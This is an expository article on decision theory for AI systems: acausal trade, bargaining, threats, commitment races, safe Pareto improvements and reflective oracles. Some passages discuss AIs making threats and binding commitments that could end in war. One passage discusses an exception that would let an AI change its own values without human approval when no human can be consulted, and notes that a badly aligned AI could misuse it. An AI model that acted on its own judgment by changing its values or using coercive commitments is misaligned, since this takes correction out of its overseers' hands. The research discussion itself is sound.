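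This would also change how people treat each other on Earth. If a player in a prisoner's dilemma believes the opponent's values are as common in the universe as their own, the player counts both payoffs equally and cooperates whatever the opponent does. Schwarz's altruistic players do the same, but this player expects distant agents to return the favour. An opponent who knows this can defect every time, so Oesterheld suggested that the player should sometimes punish defection in repeated games.

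Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025 but says the topic is not one of the organisation's current research priorities.

### Why a causal decision theorist refuses

The formula 3p − 1 holds only if B makes no statues when A does not grow forests. More generally, let r be the probability that B makes statues if A does not grow forests. A's gain from growing them is then 3(p − r) − 1, so A should trade only if p − r is greater than one third.

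Nothing A does can affect B, so for a causal decision theorist p and r are equal. By growing forests, A then gives up one statue and gets nothing in return, however certain A is that B exists and however well B predicts.

A causal agent would commit itself in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but Oesterheld pointed out that such a commitment works only if Omega has not yet copied the agent or made its prediction. Nothing A does now affects B's model of A, so a causal agent in A's position has no reason to commit itself to trading with B.

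Experience can't settle the dispute. If A grows the forests, it sees that it has fewer statues, as both sides expected. They disagree about what B does, which A never sees, and about what B would have done if A had refused.

The designers of an AI may have reasons to make it refuse acausal trades. In the discussion of Dai's post, a participant imagined two people who each build an AI to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which neither AI can see the other's code. If it is rational for the people to defect, it seems they should also build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless design. Such an AI would be a poor trading partner, and a distant AI that understood how such AIs are built would predict this.

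### Choosing among endless possible partners

A could imagine an AI that wants forests, another that wants deserts, and another that will make statues for anyone who grows no forests. A reader of Nesov's post made this objection with "No-mega", a predictor that pays $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Whether it is worth being someone who would pay Omega then depends on how likely one is to meet each predictor. With Nesov's amounts, the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega must be below about 33%.

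The objection is weaker against trade than against Nesov's example. Omega has no reason to want the $100, so No-mega seems as plausible as Omega. But an AI that wants forests gains by rewarding those who grow them, whereas an AI that rewards people for not growing them gains only if it dislikes forests. Such AIs may exist, but A can at least consider which kind is more common.

A needs evidence about what distant agents value. Oesterheld thought evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures evolve could provide at least weak evidence, because other civilisations probably evolved too. But distant AIs may not share the values of the species that built them. An agent that doesn't know which partners exist can still do small favours for many possible ones, in proportion to how likely each is to exist and reciprocate.

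An infinite universe surely contains partners of every kind, but the calculations become unreliable. Armstrong left infinite worlds out of his model because it isn't clear how to rank them. Oesterheld pointed out that if every possible world exists, everything happens somewhere whatever anyone does, so no action seems better than another. He also argued that someone who is only 50% sure that other civilisations exist should focus more on the case where they do, because the person's choice matters more there. But for someone who cares about average welfare, the case without other civilisations matters more, because one person affects the average most in a small universe.

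### Armstrong's double decrease

In the example of the two AIs, A either makes the whole trade or doesn't trade at all. In Armstrong's model, the agents choose how much to give. An agent loses almost nothing by doing the first small favour, and more with each further one. Once it has given x units of benefit, if it then gives slightly more, it loses x for each extra unit.

If both agents are certain that the other exists, each gives until it would lose as much from giving a further unit as the other would gain, which happens at x = 1. Each then loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2. If each instead thinks that the other exists with probability q, a further unit is worth giving only while the giver would lose less than q, so each stops at x = q and loses q²/2. Each expects to receive q with probability q, or q² on average, so its expected net gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

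At q = 50%, the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it is when both partners are certain to exist. Armstrong called this a double decrease, because a partner who is less likely to exist also gives less. Trade is still worthwhile at any probability above zero, since the first favours take very little to provide, but the gains soon become tiny as q falls. Ten possible partners who each have a 10% chance of existing are together worth 0.05, while one partner who is certain to exist is worth 0.5, even though the expected number of partners is one in both cases.

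Armstrong listed many reasons why networks of traders might be small. Agents might be too unusual for anyone to guess that they exist, or they might want things that others can't easily provide. Their decision procedures or ideas of fairness might be incompatible, and their designers might have built them not to trade. He had expected subtle theoretical problems but found that most of the difficulties were practical.

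His best reply was that there might be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. This is correct in his model, where the total gain grows in proportion to the number of possible partners. But the model puts no limit on how many partners an agent can do favours for, and a real agent would eventually run out of resources even if each favour used few of them.

### Whether prediction can be good enough

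Suppose that B exists with probability e and predicts A's choice correctly with probability a, whichever choice A makes. If A grows forests, it gets its statues with probability ea. If it doesn't, B wrongly expects forests and makes statues with probability e(1 − a). A should therefore trade only if e(2a − 1) is more than one third. This means B has to predict correctly more than two thirds of the time if it certainly exists, and more than five times in six if it has only a 50% chance of existing.

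These levels of accuracy are modest compared with Omega's in the usual stories, but Omega can study the people it predicts, while B has never observed A or anything A has affected. B also has to predict an agent that is trying to predict B, which leads to an endless regress if each simulates the other. Critch (2023) argued in *Acausal normalcy* that the agents should instead write out arguments about each other, using his bounded version of Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma.

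This solves the regress but not the lack of information. DupocBot's proof starts from its opponent's source code, and no one can send source code between universes. A would have to imagine possible programs, estimate how common each is, and prove things about them. If it guesses wrong, it may have a valid proof about a program that nobody runs.

According to LessWrong, the agents may need to know much less. It may be enough for A to know that B is a powerful optimiser with certain goals, because mutual cooperation is the best result that both can reach. If one could profit by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off. But this is the argument for superrationality. It works only if the two AIs reason alike, which acausal trade was not supposed to require.

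Doubts about acausal trade persist in the discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026). One participant suggested thinking of a trade as a shared contract whose terms can depend on who signs it, so each agent's decision whether to sign influences what the contract requires of the others. Another liked this but pointed out that the most convincing examples are acausal in only one direction. One side can't start or verify the trade, but the other will eventually check whether the first kept its part. The side being checked can therefore rely on ordinary reasoning about consequences, but nobody ever checks in a trade between separate universes.

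### From trades to norms

Critch thought it was wrong to focus on trade between pairs of agents, because a civilisation does better to produce something that many others value and may all reward. Suppose a hundred AIs want forests and each has only a 1% chance of existing and reciprocating. None is worth trading with alone, but the same three forests satisfy all of them. If A gives up one statue to make the forests, it can expect 100 × 0.01 × 3 = 3 statues in return, a gain of 2, which is as much as it would gain from a single certain partner.

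Civilisations could also agree on rules and refuse to trade with those that break them. Critch called the result "acausal normalcy" because he expected the rules to resemble ordinary morality. His main example was respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Boundaries are physical or causal facts that very different minds could notice, so a rule about them is easier to arrive at independently than a rule about fashion. He did not argue for this conclusion in detail. He also doubted that the rules were compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, so he did not offer them as a solution to AI safety.

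Dai replied that he saw no reason to expect norms. Each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's into a single utility function. *A question about acausal trade* had raised a similar possibility in 2012, that if all AIs trade acausally, they might all act as if they had the same goals. Critch answered Dai that merging is risky and needs rules of its own. There are several ways to combine utility functions, and an agent might exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get a larger share.

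Dai's other objection was that most civilisations may lose control of the AIs they build. The acausal economy would then consist largely of AIs with accidental goals, which would be even harder to guess. If Dai is right, human morality is a poor guide to the norms of that economy.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) proposed a version in which the parties have very unequal power. He used "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thought such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite.

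The host could influence places it can't reach by basing its actions in its own regions on its models of how agents elsewhere behave. One member of the host might want humans to act in a certain way only because another member is modelling them. If the members also model each other, they might settle on shared norms. Bostrom concluded that we have moral and self-interested reasons to respect these norms and to build superintelligence that will respect them. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms require.

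This proposal makes prediction easier on one side, since an immensely capable host does most of it. People, or their AI, still have to discover the norms without any message from the host. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether alien civilisations are rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. Bostrom allowed that the host's members might pursue conflicting aims. There might then be no common norms to discover, and an agent that wanted to trade would again have to guess about individual partners.

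## Dividing the gains and resisting threats

Two agents that read each other's source code may both be ready to cooperate and still disagree about the terms. Suppose they can share 10 units if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. The first program accepts 5 each if it can prove that the second will too. The second accepts 6 for itself and 4 for the first if it can prove that the first will accept that split. Neither finds a proof, so both get nothing.

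Barasz and colleagues listed such conflicts as an open problem in 2014. The folk theorem doesn't resolve them, since it shows only that many agreements are stable. With three players, like the pirates dividing their gold, it is also unclear which of them will form a coalition.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considered a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Both players get 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. Suppose one player offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give 14 to the first and 9 to the second. Accepting is better than getting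 8, but everyone who could read the second player's code would then make the same offer. But if players refuse everything short of their own idea of fairness, two honest players with slightly different ideas end up with 8 each.

Yudkowsky's answer was to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. Suppose one player thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks it should get 13 and leave the first player 11. They might settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. The second player could have had 12, so it lost 1 by claiming more.

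A reader suggested doing this with probabilities, and Yudkowsky later proposed a similar rule for the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a division of $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose A thinks that $5 each is fair and B demands $6. A accepts with probability just under 5/6, so B gets just under 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. The formula in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* sets the probability at (5/d)^1.01, where d is B's demand in dollars. The exponent is slightly above 1 so that higher demands earn B slightly less on average. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted such demands in an experiment cited on LessWrong's *ultimatum game* page.

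| B demands | A accepts | B expects | A expects | People accept | B expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

If B demands $6, B loses about a cent and A loses $1.67. A would have got $4 by accepting, but B would then have had an incentive to demand $6 or more. If B responds to A's demands by the same rule, A can't gain by overclaiming either. An honest disagreement still wastes $1.68 on average. Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining rule can avoid all waste without giving someone a reason to lie about their preferences.

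Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version, in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. Here A would get $4 and B $5, and they would throw away $1. Both would do better than under Yudkowsky's rule. But B would also get $5 if it claimed that A deserved only $1, so B loses nothing by hurting A. Another reader pointed out that the slightest spite would then make B do so.

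Yudkowsky's penalty may be too small if some people give in easily. If B demands $7 from everybody, B expects $6.30 from each person who accepts 90% of the time. With the acceptance rates in the table, B would profit from demanding $7 if as few as 1.3% of the population accepted that often. The penalty has to be steeper in such a population, which may be why people in experiments punish low offers more than the formula prescribes.

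### Which division is fair

The rule works with any idea of fairness, and Yudkowsky left open which one to use. The best-known candidate is Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recommended it as the only reasonable rule that does not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility.

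The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on how each player's utility is scaled either, but it can give a different answer. It gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get. Suppose A can use at most 6 of the 10 units and B can use all of them. The Nash product, a × (10 − a), is greatest when each gets 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 3.75 and B 6.25, because each then has 62.5% of their maximum. Two agents that each follow a reasonable theory could therefore demand 5 and 6.25, which is more than the 10 units available. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A would accept B's demand for 6.25 slightly less than 80% of the time.

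*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned the proposal into a general procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. From the outcomes that are in every player's set, the procedure picks one such that no other would be better for everyone. Such an outcome always exists if the sets meet a continuity condition. In one example, mutual cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks that it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall short of 0.8 by 0.1. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each, nearly a quarter less than mutual cooperation would, because both are biased in their own favor.

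Nash's solution also has the drawback of rewarding the power to do harm. If both players can use all 10 units and get nothing without an agreement, they get 5 each. Now suppose A acquires a weapon that would leave B 4 units worse off if the talks failed. The product becomes a × (14 − a), which is greatest when A gets 7 and B gets 3.

### Threats against a good predictor

The ability to predict others can make an agent easier to exploit. If the agent foresees that its opponent will reject any offer below $9 and chooses its best response, it offers $9.

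Arbital illustrates this with a "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma", in which either player can also choose a nuclear option that makes both lose 100. The second player, who will see the first player's move, adopts a policy of defecting if the first cooperates and using the nuclear option otherwise. A first player that follows causal decision theory predicts this and cooperates, because getting 0 is better than losing 100.

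The second player in this story follows logical decision theory, Arbital's name for the family that includes UDT and functional decision theory. It chose its policy by working out how the first player would respond to each possible policy. A more sophisticated opponent can exploit this method by threatening to use the nuclear option unless the second player's policy is to cooperate unconditionally. According to Arbital, the theories as written would give in. They ought to refuse, or at least refuse often enough that the threat isn't worth making, but nobody has derived this behaviour from a general theory.

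We can see what such refusals cost in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. These payoffs come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9 each | 5 for the first, 1 for the second |
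| **First driver swerves** | 1 for the first, 5 for the second | 3 each |

Suppose the first driver considers a payoff of 3 each fair, and the second has visibly thrown away the steering wheel. If the first swerves with probability just under 6/7, the second gets just under 3 on average and would have done better to swerve. But the first driver now averages about −0.4, compared with 1 for always swerving. Refusing threats is worthwhile only if it prevents enough of them, and for that, people who might make threats must foresee the refusal.

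The policy also depends on where a demand comes from. As *ultimatum game* points out, nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But if somebody might have built a robot to demand $9, one should give it $9 at most 55% of the time, or everyone will build such robots.

Threats are also hard to distinguish from hard bargaining. Someone who values their used car at $5,000 may refuse to sell it for less than $7,700 to a buyer who values it at $8,000. If the seller carries out the refusal, both lose, as with a threat. One difference is that a blackmailer who carries out a threat leaves the victim worse off than if the two had never met, while the car buyer ends up no worse off. But this test doesn't settle every case. A strike leaves a company worse off than it was the day before, but perhaps no worse off than if the strikers had never worked there.

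Yudkowsky's 2013 post used the Nash equilibrium as the baseline. If bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than it would in equilibrium only if its opponent does too. This rules out giving in to blackmail. But Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver dares and the second swerves, and another in which the roles are reversed. Each driver can claim that the equilibrium favouring them is the baseline and that the other driver is making the threat.

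### Commitment races

An agent has a reason to commit before others do if they will adapt to its commitments. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting competition a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect them to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do so before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

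Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demands above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Even intelligent agents might not foresee this and choose better commitments, because the race to commit first gives them a reason to act before they have thought carefully. Others may be learning about them while they think.

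Another objection is that people seldom fight damaging battles over such things. Kokotajlo answered that people can rarely bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code, and could prove to others that it had. He wasn't certain the problem was serious, but thought solving bargaining might be even more important than giving AI the right values.

Updateless agents seem to have an advantage, because they choose a policy as if they had not yet learned what others have committed to. Nobody can bully such an agent just by committing first and letting it find out. But Kokotajlo pointed out that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. The agent still has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy, and thinking can include working out what other agents will do. If it stops early, it may commit to a policy based on a bad guess. In the game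 of Chicken above, daring is better if the chance that the other driver will dare is below 1/6. Two updateless drivers who each put this chance at 10% would both adopt a policy of daring, and they would crash even if each learned in time that the other wasn't going to swerve.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

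Making commitments conditional doesn't necessarily help. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a case with two AIs. Before either can check what the other has done, each binds a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible. But an AI known to back down invites high demands, so both may prefer to commit unconditionally.

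### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach aims to reduce the harm when agents fail to agree. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would by default go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

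One worry is that people will take more risks if failure does less harm. Suppose we change the game of Chicken so that each driver loses only 2 in a crash instead of 9. A driver now does better by daring whenever the other driver's chance of daring is below 2/5, rather than below 1/6. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, they dare more often, and each driver's average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.2.

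Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving every outcome in proportion. In their version, the second player has an extra action, "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second 0 whatever the first does. The second player would never choose it, since swerving is always better. But the players can agree in advance to use it and share the 8. They each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write determines what they then do:

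| Written choices, first and second player | Original payoffs | What the players do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Second concedes, first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

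Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves the difference in payoff between daring and swerving, whatever the other player does, so daring is better, as before, only when the other player's chance of daring is below 1/6. If the players choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree about who would have won. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

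This argument assumes that players play two games the same way if they differ only in their labels and the scale of each player's payoffs, and that players never use an action that is always worse than another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses similar assumptions to compare games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

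The players must also be able to bind themselves. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. In a 2026 paper, they found that safe Pareto improvements exist in almost every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed, if the players can also make insurance-like contracts with an outsider.

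### When each side would agree

Everyone may be better off if they all adopt a safe Pareto improvement, but each player also has to want to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this question with programs that can renegotiate. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers in one of three slots. Slot 1 gives the first employer 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives the first 1 and the second 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

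Each assistant has a default program and a plan for improving on bad outcomes. The assistants first work out what the two default programs would do. If these would choose different slots and both plans give the same alternative, such as slot 3, the assistants choose that alternative. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that if a player is certain nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate, some program that can renegotiate does at least as well, by the player's own expectations, as any program that can't. Under similar assumptions, each player is also willing to settle for the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In the scheduling game this payoff is 1 each, which slot 3 provides. If both assistants insist on their favourite slots and then settle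 on slot 3, neither gets more than it would have got by giving in. The Center on Long-Term Risk noted that Yudkowsky's rule for unfair deals rests on a similar idea. Players aren't guaranteed more than this lowest payoff, because they may still disagree about which larger improvement to choose.

The fallback also makes insisting less risky. An assistant that insists on its favourite slot may get 0 without the fallback, but with it gets at least 1. That is the most it could get by giving in, so it may as well insist. Both employers may then get 1, although tossing a coin between the first two slots would give them an average of 2 each.

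The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks agents will agree to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. One version of this condition requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. A stricter version requires those demands to stay the same whether or not the agent expects its counterpart to take part. The Center has not settled which version is necessary. It also worries that an agent might bargain more aggressively against others because they are willing to renegotiate.

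The order of decisions matters most for surrogate goals, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. An agent might decide to care about a worthless file as much as something valuable. If it gives in to threats against the file just as readily, and deleting the file is easier for the blackmailer, the blackmailer will threaten the file instead. Nothing of value is lost if the blackmailer carries out the threat. But if the agent makes its other bargaining decisions first, knowing that it will adopt this goal, it may bargain recklessly, and the blackmailer has less reason to accept the substitute.

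Oesterheld has pointed out that showing a new arrangement is better than the default doesn't show that agents should choose it, because some third option might suit one of the agents better still. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid part of this problem by considering improvements on any program a player might have used, rather than on a single default.

The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks developers could accidentally prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. The exception would have to be narrow, since an AI with bad values might describe other changes to its values as surrogate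 goals.

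## Why research on one AI kept involving other agents

Research on threats and commitment races could be relevant even to a programme that expected one dominant AI (a singleton), because only some of this work treated the second agent as a rival on Earth. In the rest, the second agent was something that even a singleton, with nobody on Earth to bargain with, might have to reason about.

| Work | What the second agent stood for | Could a singleton face it? |
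|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem and UDT | A predictor that tests a decision theory | Yes, its own programmers might predict it |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | The same AI running elsewhere | Yes, if it runs on several machines |
| Self-modification | The AI's own successor | Yes, whenever it rewrites itself |
| Reflective oracles | An equally capable part of the environment | Yes, if the equal is a copy, or before the AI becomes dominant |
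| Acausal trade | A distant superintelligence | Yes, there may be other singletons out of reach |
| Bargaining and threats | A rival on Earth | No |

FairBot and PrudentBot fit into more than one row, because their opponent can be any program whose code they can read, including a copy, a successor or a rival's AI.

The table was written with hindsight. The reasons researchers gave at the time were narrower, and most came from decision theory.

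### The reasons researchers gave at the time

In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein used a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy to show why it is hard to say what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a footnote, they acknowledged that a problem with two agents also belongs to game theory, but considered the label secondary. They wanted a procedure that finds the best available action in every setting, even one with no clear boundary between agent and environment. They listed the theorem about cooperating programs under the same heading because it suggested new approaches to counterfactuals.

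Soares and Fallenstein also had a practical reason to consider other agents. Other actors may base their behaviour on imperfect but well-informed predictions of what an AI will do. They thought ordinary causal reasoning might be enough to make an AI superintelligent and still lead it to act in undesirable ways, even if its goals were otherwise sound.

The history that MIRI published in 2014 gives a similar account. Nesov recalled that he worked out in May 2010 how one program's decision could control another's, and that Slepnev then applied the technique to the prisoner's dilemma. Nesov summarized the later proof of cooperation in Peano Arithmetic as a demonstration that UDT can handle a non-trivial problem. LaVictoire called modal combat a "toy universe" for studying advanced decision theory, and suggested that a modified version might help with the problem of blackmail.

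LaVictoire also saw the results as at least a hint that good communication can make cooperation possible without the usual burden of enforcement and punishment. To him, they also suggested that rational agents have an incentive to be simple and easy to verify. He compared modal combat to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which had shown the value of being "tough but fair".

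Most of the interest in second agents came from decision theory, but some people were also curious about how two unrelated AIs would treat each other. Slepnev had independent AIs in mind from the start. In his 2010 post, written as Cousin it, he tried to formalise a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed, in which a player cooperates exactly when it expects the other player's choice to match its own. Until then, people knew how to make this work only for identical programs. Slepnev asked whether an AI built by humans would also cooperate with an extraterrestrial one of completely different design.

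### Löb's theorem and AIs that trust themselves

Research on self-modification involves a second agent because an AI that rewrites itself creates a successor. In the strategy conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky called each self-modification a potentially critical failure, since an error could permanently distort the system's purpose. If the successor is smarter, the original can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

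Suppose that an AI acts only when it can prove in PA that an action is safe, and that it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will act only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The second step requires □p → p for every statement p about the safety of an action. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □p → p only when it can prove p itself. So the AI can't trust its own proof system enough to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, unless it has already proved that each action the successor might take is safe. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem is also the reason two FairBots cooperate.

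Filan suggested to Oesterheld that work on the obstacle might have had everyone thinking about Löb's theorem, which would explain how anyone came to apply such an obscure theorem to cooperation. He called this a theory and said he hadn't heard any of the researchers confirm it.

The dates partly support him. Yudkowsky published *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* in August 2008, almost two years before Slepnev's post of 30 July 2010. The guide remarks in parentheses that self-modifying AIs may have a problem if they can't trust a proof system equivalent to their own. Slepnev's post is listed among the later posts that link to the guide. Slepnev had only just taken up the subject, so he may well have learned partly from the guide.

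However, the formal work that Soares and Fallenstein cited on the obstacle dates from 2013 or later, after Slepnev's discovery. In 2010 there was only the theorem, a popular explanation of it, and a remark about self-trust. Filan is probably right about where the tool came from, but Slepnev used it to solve a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma and didn't mention successors.

### Why AIXI can't have an equal

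MIRI's work on reflective oracles is the clearest case of research on one agent that came to involve others. It began with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000.

AIXI builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts what they would output next. AIXI considers programs that also respond to its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

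Some programs run forever without producing an output, so the predictor needs a halting oracle, which determines whether a program will stop, to avoid getting stuck on them. But a halting oracle works only for programs that don't use one themselves. AIXI can therefore consider worlds that contain any ordinary computer, but not a world that contains another AIXI.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw". They regarded Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI as the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning in the real world, where an agent's environment can contain systems as powerful as the agent. An AI about as intelligent as a person has equals in the people around it, and any AI might meet a copy of itself, so this reason for studying other agents applies even without two rival superintelligences.

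### Oracles that answer at random

The remedy is an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined it for machines that can toss coins and always finish with an output of 0 or 1. Given a machine M and a probability p, the oracle indicates whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
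- If it is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The third rule covers machines that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1. Either answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer yes at random half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rule lets the oracle randomize.

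Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that follows these rules for every such machine. Their proof uses a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem that Nash used to prove that games have equilibria.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating its environment, which avoids the endless loop that occurs when two programs run each other. Suppose the first and second actions have expected utilities u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2, which is true exactly when the second action is better. For example, if the first action brings $20, with a utility of 1, and the second brings $15, with a utility of 0.75, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

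### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, where the first player wants the choices to match and the second wants them to differ, two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly and respond as well as possible. If the first is going to play heads, the second will predict this and play tails. The first will predict that and play tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Giving both players halting oracles doesn't help, because each would then have to predict a machine that also has one.

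With a reflective oracle, the first player's question reduces to whether the second will play heads with a probability greater than 1/2. There are three cases:

| Probability that the second plays heads | What the first does | The second's best response | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | Always plays heads | Always play tails | No |
| Less than 1/2 | Always plays tails | Always play heads | No |
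| Exactly 1/2 | Follows the oracle's random answer | Either side, if the first plays heads half the time | Yes |

Only the last case is possible, so each plays heads half the time, as in the game's Nash equilibrium. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle's answers. Modal agents have no equilibrium in this game, because each settles on a single action that the other can predict.

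Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and actions. Each agent treats the other players as part of its environment, and finds its best action in the same way whether or not the environment contains other players. Ordinary game theory instead begins with a list of the players and treats them as special objects.

This doesn't produce the cooperation that FairBot achieves. The agents follow causal decision theory, and in the prisoner's dilemma defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. With the payoffs divided by 3 to fit the scale, the agent asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The oracle answers yes, so the agent defects, even against its own copy.

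If a game has several equilibria, the oracle also determines which one the players reach. For every equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Two drivers in the game of Chicken would never crash if they shared an oracle that made one dare and the other swerve. But this assumes away the problem behind commitment races, in which the drivers don't know whose favourite equilibrium they are playing.

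### Learning to predict an equal

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* already know what game they are in and how the others choose. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) studies agents that have to learn both from experience.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about repeated games in 1993. Suppose each player starts with beliefs that give positive probability to what the others will actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. If all the players update these beliefs and play as well as possible given them, their play eventually comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium. It is difficult to find a set of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and still contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

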